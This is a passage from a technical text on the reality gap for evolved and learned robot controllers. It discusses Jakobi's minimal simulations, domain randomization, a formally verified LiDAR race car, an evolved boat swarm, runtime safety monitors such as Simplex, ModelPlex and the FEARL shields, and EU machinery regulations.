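Jakobi tested this on a Khepera that had to drive along a corridor, notice which side a light shone from, and turn towards that side at a T-junction. His simulation contained no T-junction. The simulated robot drove down one straight corridor, then the program turned it 90 degrees and placed it in the middle of a second. This left a continuous wall behind the robot where the real maze had an opening. Jakobi made the sensor readings from that stretch of wall unreliable by setting them high in some trials, low in others and random in the rest. He also varied the corridor's width between 13 and 23 cm, its length between 40 and 60 cm, and the robot's starting direction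 by up to 22.5 degrees either way.

The simulation took about 300 lines of code and two small tables of numbers. Jakobi reports that controllers with reliably high scores behaved very robustly on the real Khepera, and that controllers that steered a second robot towards a triangle and away from a square also behaved very robustly. If the designer adds too much variation, the search fails to find a reliable controller, which is safer than finding one that works only in simulation.

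The method protects only against artefacts that the designer has noticed, and Jakobi says that artefacts can be hard to spot. It also relies on controllers scoring well in *every* trial, whereas fitness is usually an average over trials. A controller that fails one trial in a hundred because of an artefact loses only about 1% of its average score, so selection may keep it.

Other researchers put more effort into measuring the robot. In *Structured Composition of Evolved Robotic Controllers*, Duarte, Oliveira and Christensen recorded an e-puck's proximity sensors for ten seconds at each of a series of distances from a wall, and gave the simulated sensors matching noise. They evolved networks and combined them into a controller that had to take the robot out of a room with obstacles, through a maze to a second robot, and back with it. The controller completed this task in more than 90% of attempts,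 both in simulation and on the real robot. The gap between simulation and reality was very small, but the robot could still have failed in nearly one attempt in ten.

### Testing transfer during the search

*Evolution of Collective Behaviors for a Real Swarm of Aquatic Surface Robots* (Duarte, Costa and colleagues, 2016) describes the transferability approach of Koos, Mouret and Doncieux, which uses the real robot during the search. The approach treats performance in simulation and performance on the real robot as separate objectives. The algorithm occasionally transfers a candidate to the robot and uses the results to update a surrogate model, a quick approximation that predicts how well the other candidates would transfer.

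Suppose one walking controller covers 10 metres in simulation but only 3 on the robot, while another covers 8 metres in simulation and 7 on the robot. Selection on simulated distance alone favours the first. With two objectives, the algorithm keeps both, and the engineers can choose the second. However, as in embodied evolution, a dangerous candidate can do damage when it is tested on the robot, and the surrogate model can be wrong about candidates unlike those already tested there.

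Testing a controller in a second simulator is cheaper than testing it on a robot. Antoine Ligot and Mauro Birattari found that they could reproduce effects of the reality gap in robot swarms by changing simulators. Engineers can use a second simulator to reject controllers that depend on the first one's peculiarities before any robot moves. One of the quadrotor networks from the 2026 evolution-strategy trials passed in the first simulator but crashed in a more detailed one. A controller that works in both may still fail on the robot if both simulators leave out the same thing.

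### Current remedies

Engineers now use Jakobi's idea of variation between trials on a much larger scale, under the name domain randomization. The simulator varies masses, friction, lighting, textures, delays and sensor errors, and the controller has to work under all these variations. Aljalbout and colleagues credit the method with some of the best-known results in robot learning, including four-legged walking and champion-level drone racing. Reinforcement learning produced most of these controllers, but an evolutionary algorithm can score its candidates in the same varied simulations.

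One method automatically widens the range of each simulator parameter as the controller succeeds, and another sets the ranges from recorded data. Engineers can also make the simulator more accurate by measuring its parameters on the robot or by training a network to correct its predictions. Some controllers instead adapt, using the robot's recent movements to estimate how it currently responds to commands.

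Measurements can't always determine a simulator's parameters, because different values can fit the same data. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot pushing a block across a table, where greater mass and greater friction both increase the resistance. A 2 kg block with a friction coefficient of 0.2 resists a slow push as much as a 1 kg block with a coefficient of 0.4. But if both blocks slide free at the same speed, the heavier one travels twice as far. A simulator fitted only to slow pushes could therefore be badly wrong about what the block might hit.

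For swarms, a detailed simulator is often too slow because the search has to evaluate thousands of controllers. *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors* (2025) uses a lightweight simulator that exaggerates the effects of uncertain events, such as collisions between robots, based on observations of real robots. The study used eight physical robots. The 1995 Khepera results suggest that such exaggerations should vary between trials so that no controller can depend on them.

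Engineers can judge a simulator by testing several controllers both in simulation and on the robot, then correlating the two sets of scores. A high correlation helps them choose between designs, but it doesn't show that the simulated scores are accurate. If three controllers collide in 1%, 2% and 3% of simulated runs and in 11%, 12% and 13% of real ones, the correlation is perfect, yet the simulation understates every collision rate by ten percentage points.

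In the last step of their method for transferring controllers from simulation to physical robots, Aljalbout and colleagues adjust the simulation to match the robot's real performance and retrain the controller. The physical runs then become part of the search, and the new controller needs its own physical tests.

### A racing car with a safety proof

A formal proof yields a definite prediction that physical runs can contradict. In 2020, Ivanov and colleagues tested such predictions with a one-tenth-scale race car. Its neural network controllers were trained by reinforcement learning rather than evolved.

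The car drove at up to about 2.4 metres per second along a hallway with a right-angled turn. Its only sensor was a LiDAR, which measures distances with laser beams. The network read the distances and set the steering ten times a second. The aim was to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm range in the middle of the hallway would stay at least 30 cm from the walls for seven seconds.

A full scan has 1,081 beams, far more than the verifier could handle. Ivanov and colleagues trained 12 networks that used 21 beams each, and the verifier proved the property for ten of them. It divided the starting range into slices and checked each one separately, taking 1 to 6.5 hours per slice on average. Three of the ten networks needed slices finer than the standard 0.5 cm, a sign that small changes in their inputs had large effects. For the other two networks, the verifier had found no proof when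 the experimenters stopped it.

Each network then drove the real car ten times in a hallway with the same dimensions as the model, first with most reflective surfaces covered and then with the hallway as it normally was. A run counted as safe if the car did not hit a wall:

| Result of verification | Networks | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with standard slices | 7 | 64 of 70 | 52 of 70 |
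| Proved with finer slices | 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Not proved | 2 | 19 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

With the surfaces covered, the networks with proofs were safe in 90% of runs. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the hallway resembles the model. The runs do show that the model was fairly accurate in those conditions, but not that the networks with proofs were safer, because the two without proofs did just as well.

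In the ordinary hallway, one network with a proof crashed in all ten runs, while one without a proof was safe in eight. The proof was correct, but it assumed that every beam returned the distance to the wall. Shiny surfaces deflected some beams away from the sensor, which gave the car a reading that meant there was no wall in that direction. The remaining crashes in the covered hallway had the same kind of cause.

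The networks that needed only standard slices did better in the ordinary hallway. Their training method is a likelier explanation than their ease of verification. Six of the seven were trained with a newer learning algorithm and were safe in 50 of 60 runs, while the seventh was trained with the older algorithm and was safe in only 2 of 10.

Ivanov and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulation by making five beams fail at random near the turn. With these failures, four networks were safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of simulated runs. On the real car, the same four had been safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 runs out of ten. The physical crashes therefore revealed a fault that engineers could add to the simulator.

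The learning algorithms could not train a network to drive safely with missing beams, even when training included the usual random starting positions and sensor noise, because a deflected beam changes a reading far more than ordinary noise does. Missing beams would also make safety harder to prove. If any five of the 21 beams could fail, there would be 20,349 possible combinations at each of the car's 70 decisions.

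Ten runs per network are also too few to certify any network as safe. A network that was safe in all ten could still have a crash rate of up to 26%, at 95% confidence.

### An evolved swarm on the water

Duarte, Costa and their colleagues took evolved controllers out of the laboratory with a swarm of ten small boats, which they built and tested in Lisbon. Each boat was 60 cm long, cost about €300 and had a top speed of 1.7 metres per second. It had a satellite positioning receiver and a compass, and broadcast its position to its neighbours every second. An evolved neural network set its speed and turning rate.

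The networks evolved entirely in simulation. The simulator moved the boats according to measurements of one real boat and did not model the flow of water. It varied the number of boats, their starting positions and their motor speeds, and added sensor errors and currents. The fitness functions also penalised boats for coming within 3 metres of each other.

Duarte and colleagues tested the swarm over four days in a semi-enclosed basin measuring 300 by 190 metres and connected to the river Tagus. The wind blew at 15 to 40 km/h, and the boats drifted twice as fast as in the simulator. The main tests used eight boats:

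| Task | Length of each run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Travel together between four points | 4 minutes | All three networks reached the points and avoided collisions |
| Spread out to 20 metres apart | 90 seconds | The best network was off by 2 metres on average, compared with about 1 metre in simulation |
| Gather into one group | 3 minutes | One network did better than in simulation, one worse and one about the same |
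| Patrol a marked area | 5 minutes | Coverage was better than in simulation because some boats were faster |

In a further demonstration, the swarm combined these behaviours to travel to an area, measure its water temperature and return.

This is good evidence that evolved controllers can do useful work outside a laboratory. It also shows that simulated scores may be a poor measure of the differences between controllers. The three networks for spreading out scored about the same in simulation, but two of them did considerably worse than the third on the water. All three held position by moving in small, slow circles, and the real boats made larger circles that took them out of position.

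Hardware faults were frequent. Motors cut out temporarily, leaving boats stationary or turning in circles, position readings were often wrong, and low batteries reduced power. The swarm's overall performance barely declined, which Duarte and colleagues count as robustness. Safety, though, depends on each boat, because a swarm can finish its patrol while one boat drifts into the path of another vessel.

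Some boats also briefly left the patrol area because of wind, currents, position errors or crowding. This reduced their coverage only slightly. If the boundary had marked the edge of a swimming area, each crossing would have violated the safety property.

The safety arrangements that Duarte and colleagues describe mainly concern where they ran the trials. They worked in sheltered water with the marina's permission and cooperation, after preliminary tests at a naval base with the navy's permission. The controllers had no sensors for other vessels. Duarte and colleagues leave safe behaviour around vessels to future work and suggest that it may require hand-written behaviours alongside the evolved ones.

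### Operating hours and incidents

The runs in the Lisbon article total roughly two hours, and the longest with an exact reported time lasted 15 minutes. Even if no boat had touched anything in those two hours, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the swarm averaged fewer than about 1.5 collisions per hour. The other physical trials of evolved controllers described so far, from the DelFly's 26 flights to the cart and quadrotor runs of 2026, were also short and supervised. None was a long-term deployment from which anyone could calculate an accident rate.

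Calculating an incident rate would require a record of hours in use, conditions, controller versions, every incident, and every time a person stepped in. If a supervisor catches a robot just before it hits a wall, the log will contain no collision, even though the robot would have hit the wall without supervision.

Experimenters also designed most of these trials to show that a controller could do its task. They did use a fan to disturb the cart and quadrotor, and Duarte and colleagues removed four boats in the middle of a patrol to see how the rest would respond. Neither test put a person, another vessel or a fragile object in the robot's way. The racing car's worst failures occurred without any added disturbance, when the experimenters uncovered the shiny surfaces in an ordinary hallway.

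## Safeguards that do not rely on the evolved controller

A few hours of supervised trials give little evidence of how often an evolved controller will cause an accident, and proving the controller safe may not be feasible. Engineers can instead add a simpler part that can override the controller, so that the guarantee depends on the simpler part. A long-established version is the Simplex architecture, in which one controller performs the task and a verified backup controller replaces its unsafe actions. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes this architecture as background to its own method.

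The controllers in the studies below were not evolved, but the argument also applies to evolved controllers because it does not depend on where the commands come from.

### One control cycle

A robot with such a safeguard repeats the following steps, perhaps ten times a second:

1. The controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor calculates where the robot could be by the next check if it carries out that action.
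3. The monitor checks whether a fallback, such as braking to a stop, would still keep the robot safe from there.
4. If so, the robot carries out the proposed action. If not, it starts the fallback immediately.

For a robot moving at speed $v$ that brakes at a rate $a$ after a delay $\tau$, the stopping distance is

$$d_{\text{stop}}=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 1 m/s, with braking of 2 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the stopping distance is $0.1+0.25=0.35$ metres, so the monitor must act before the clear distance ahead falls below that. If it checks only every 0.1 seconds, the robot can travel another 0.1 metres before the next check, so the monitor can let the robot continue at 1 m/s only if at least 0.45 metres are clear. At 1.5 m/s the stopping distance is 0.71 metres, so the monitor may reject a command to speed up where it would allow the robot to hold its speed.

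The proof is a short induction. The robot starts in a state where the fallback would work. Each action that passes the check leaves it in another such state. If an action fails the check, the robot can use the fallback, because the previous check confirmed that it would work. The proof doesn't depend on the controller's fitness or size. A mutated controller needs no new proof as long as the monitor and the robot stay the same, so a monitor could also protect a robot whose controller evolves while it works.

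The safeguard does not make the robot useful. The rougher of the two controllers in the walled arena drove at 0.25 m/s until it hit a wall, then turned away. With this monitor and the same brakes, it would stop within about 2.5 cm of the wall without hitting it. If only contact makes it turn, it would stay there permanently.

Engineers could run the monitor during evolution, so that selection favours controllers that cope with being stopped. Such controllers might then rely on the monitor to brake at every wall, and nothing else would stop the robot if the monitor failed. Engineers also have to prevent evolution from changing the monitor's settings. When evolution could adjust how strongly the e-puck robots' avoidance reflex responded, the reflex became weaker in all three runs.

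### Looking ahead without a formula

Many machines have no simple stopping formula. Henzinger and colleagues instead use a certificate function and check it only in the region the machine could reach soon. Their monitor requires a model of the machine and the limits on its commands, but no access to the controller.

If readings arrive every $\varepsilon$ seconds and the fallback needs $h$ seconds, the monitor must look $2\varepsilon+h$ seconds ahead and finish its calculation in less than $\varepsilon$ seconds. The robot in the braking example takes 0.6 seconds to stop, including the delay. With a reading every 0.1 seconds, its monitor would have to look 0.8 seconds ahead and finish in less than 0.1 seconds.

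Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with a control interval of 100 milliseconds. Each check took less than 16 milliseconds on average, even when the monitor looked 20 seconds ahead. A conventional verifier had been unable to determine in two hours whether one of the certificates was valid.

The monitor gave more warnings when it looked further ahead. With one invalid certificate, it warned in 5 of 323 runs when looking 4 seconds ahead and in 181 when looking 20 seconds ahead. A warning means the certificate fails somewhere the satellite might go, so some of those runs may have been safe. But looking only a short way ahead can leave too little time to react, and Henzinger and colleagues caution that a fallback may start too late if the machine is already close to leaving its safe region.

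### A safety net for reaching waypoints

In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues designed a monitor for the MRZR, an autonomous US Army ground vehicle. A neural network had to drive the vehicle to a series of waypoints, each with a location, heading and speed limit.

Here, a state is safe if the vehicle can still reach the waypoint, facing the right way, within a stated margin of error. Kopylov and colleagues describe the vehicle by the centers of its tightest possible left and right turns. Each center has a forbidden zone near the waypoint, where the vehicle may be too close to line itself up. This description gave much simpler formulas than position and velocity, which had produced expressions that took hours just to simplify.

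They proved two theorems with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about software controlling physical motion:

- If the vehicle is in a safe state and takes a safe action for a given time, it remains in a safe state.
- In every safe state, either the vehicle has reached the waypoint or some steering command is safe for at least a short time.

A companion tool, ModelPlex, turned the proof into a monitor consisting of a list of inequalities. If the network's command satisfies them, the vehicle carries it out; otherwise, the monitor supplies a safe alternative. Checking the inequalities takes almost no computing time.

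The theorems do not guarantee that the vehicle makes progress, since a vehicle standing still in a safe state remains safe. The second theorem sets no minimum for the "short time", so it suits a controller that can change its command at any instant. A computer that decides every 0.1 seconds needs a command that is safe for the whole 0.1 seconds. The theorems also do not cover obstacles, so a separate planner has to choose waypoints around them, and nobody had verified the planner.

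In a simple simulation, an early network reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints. Kopylov and colleagues also tested the safety net successfully in that simulation, but they don't report how often it intervened or how much it slowed the vehicle. On the real vehicle, an early definition of feasibility was too cautious and ruled out too many of the planner's waypoints, so the researchers relaxed it and proved the theorems again. The proof took several person-months.

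Kopylov and colleagues did not use the monitor on the real vehicle, an MRZR, because the proof did not match the vehicle closely enough. The proof assumes a vehicle that is a single point, steers instantly and drives on flat ground. The MRZR responded less quickly and accurately than that, so they retrained the network in a more realistic simulator. The testers reported that the new network drove the MRZR well.

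### A large controller with a small safety module

Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, divide the work differently in a system called FEARL. A large controller, built from pretrained image and language models, interprets the scene and the instruction. It passes a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, to a safety module, a neural network with two layers of 32 units. The safety module also reads sensors such as a LiDAR, and it chooses the robot's action.

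The safety rules refer only to the sensor readings. One rule, for example, forbids driving forwards when all the front LiDAR beams read 0.2 metres or less. A verifier looks for regions of the safety module's inputs where the module obeys the rules whatever numbers the large controller sends, so even a controller that completely misreads the scene cannot make the module break a rule there. Outside those regions, another program, called a shield, checks each action and replaces any that breaks a rule.

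Corsi and colleagues tested four versions in simulation. SmolVLA is an existing model that turns images and instructions into robot actions.

| Task | Share of inputs certified | Violations without shield | Success without shield | Success with shield | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional test world | 99.4% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.09% |
| Wheeled robot indoors, custom controller | 78.9% | 1.3% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 0.12% |
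| Wheeled robot indoors, SmolVLA | 91.2% | 2.7% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 1.13% |
| Four-legged robot outdoors | 82.7% | 1.6% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 0.74% |

No violations occurred in any of the tests with the shield. Corsi and colleagues describe the loss of performance as small, which is fair for three of the versions. The SmolVLA version lost 12 percentage points, although the shield replaced only about one action in 90. That version also had the largest certified share of the three robot versions, so the certified share was a poor predictor of how much the shield would disrupt the task.

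The certificate is weaker than an ordinary proof because it establishes, with 99.99% confidence, only that the module breaks a rule in at most 0.5% of the certified region, measured by volume. The shield does not check actions in that region, so the robot would carry out any that break a rule. How often this happens depends on which inputs the robot encounters. If some inputs arose 100 times as often as they would under an even spread, Corsi and colleagues' formula would allow violations in up to 39% of steps for the custom indoor controller. The tests suggest a far lower rate but do not guarantee it.

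They also tested a version on a real wheeled robot in a 2.5 by 1.8 metre space. With the shield, the robot reached its goal in 61.1% of 18 runs and never collided. Without it, the robot succeeded equally often but collided in 27.8% of runs, which corresponds to 5 in 18. The shield very probably helped, but after only 18 runs the true collision rate with it could still be as high as 15%, at 95% confidence. In one run the position tracker gave a wrong location and the robot lost its way, but it kept avoiding obstacles because the safety module relied on the LiDAR.

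### Assumptions about sensors, brakes and fallbacks

A monitor can only respond to hazards that its sensors detect. When the LiDAR on the real FEARL robot got no valid reading in a direction, the software filled in the maximum range of 3 metres. A shiny surface that deflected the beams would therefore look like open space, which is the fault that made the verified racing cars crash. The software also averaged the last three to five scans, which were taken at about ten a second. If an object appeared 0.15 metres away in a direction that had been clear, a five-scan average would not fall below 0.2 metres until all five scans had detected it, about half a second later.

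The rules can fail to cover an object that the sensors detect. The robot uses 11 beams, 18 degrees apart, and the rule about driving forwards applies only when three neighbouring beams all read 0.2 metres or less. A thin table leg straight ahead might interrupt only the middle beam, and the module could then drive into it without breaking any rule.

Errors in the braking model are just as serious. If a wet floor halves the braking in the earlier example, the robot needs 0.6 metres to stop. A monitor that still assumes 0.35 metres would let it hit the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s. The calculation also assumes a stationary obstacle. If a person walks towards the robot at 1.5 m/s, they cover 0.9 metres in the 0.6 seconds the robot takes to stop with normal braking, so the monitor has to act when they are still 1.25 metres apart. FEARL's rules contain no braking calculation. Its simulated indoor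 robot moves at most 6.3 cm per decision, so acting at 0.2 metres leaves some room to react, but the same rule would act too late for the robot travelling at 1 m/s.

The robot must also have a safe fallback. Stopping works for a slow wheeled robot on level ground, but a drone that stops its motors falls, and a stopped boat drifts. Even a wheeled robot may have no permitted action. The indoor FEARL robot can turn left, turn right or drive forwards, but it has no stop action. If all its outer beams on both sides read 0.2 metres or less, its rules forbid all three actions.

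Some hazards cannot be defined by the distances that the monitor uses. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a robot that should not put a glass near the edge of a table. LiDAR distances do not identify a glass, and a monitor that could recognise one would need some of the complex perception that the design was meant to keep out of the proof. Lehman's vase is a similar problem for an office-cleaning robot. A distance monitor can stop the robot from driving into a vase that the LiDAR detects, but not from pulling the cloth from under it.

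### What regulators and standards require

Machinery sold in the European Union must currently comply with a 2006 directive. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the Machinery Regulation, replaces it on 20 January 2027. The regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. A monitor that overrides a controller to prevent collisions performs such a function.

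According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, six categories of product will need assessment by an independent third party. Two of these categories cover systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that perform safety functions. One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such systems built in.

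This gives manufacturers a practical reason to separate the safeguard from the evolved controller. The machine probably falls outside both categories if a fixed, hand-written monitor performs the safety function, but probably inside them if a controller that keeps evolving performs it, assuming that evolution counts as machine learning. A network that engineers evolve or train and then freeze is harder to place, because the Regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving behaviour".

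The Regulation also sets requirements for control systems:

- Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations.
- The machine must not change its own settings or rules, even while learning, if the change could lead to a hazardous situation.
- A self-evolving control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at all times.
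- Software-based safety systems must be able to record data on their safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

A monitor that enforces a boundary is an obvious way to keep a machine within its movement space. Under the Regulation, manufacturers must also assess the hazards they can foresee from a machine's intended evolution after sale. If current technology does not allow them to meet every objective, they must come as close as possible. The Regulation exempts machinery specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, which probably includes many of the robots in evolutionary experiments.

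The EU's AI Act would have imposed further technical requirements on AI that performs a safety function in a machine, but in July 2026 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed how these apply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission must now write the requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, which follows occupational risks in Europe, says the aim is to reorganise the requirements without removing them, but the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change concerning, because a failure of AI that protects workers can kill or seriously injure them.

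The July law also clarifies that an AI system has a safety function under the AI Act only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. A system intended only for automation or better performance does not qualify. An evolved controller whose only stated purpose is to do a job efficiently would therefore not count as a safety component, even if its fitness function penalized collisions.

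Technical standards do not yet fully cover machine learning. Fink, Adiego and colleagues reviewed them in 2025 in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*. The main functional-safety standard for the process industry, IEC 61511, does not consider neural networks for safety systems. Three newer documents address machine learning and recommend formal methods for high-risk systems: ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, ISO/IEC 24029 and ISO/IEC 5469. According to EUROGIP, no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the Machinery Regulation.

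A training objective does not count as evidence of safety under the Regulation's requirements for control systems or the guidance that Fink and colleagues describe. In that guidance, safety engineers derive requirements from a risk analysis, control engineers turn these into a precise specification, and specialists in formal methods translate the specification into properties that a tool can check. A manufacturer could list a collision penalty among its design measures, but it would still have to show that the finished machine meets the requirements.
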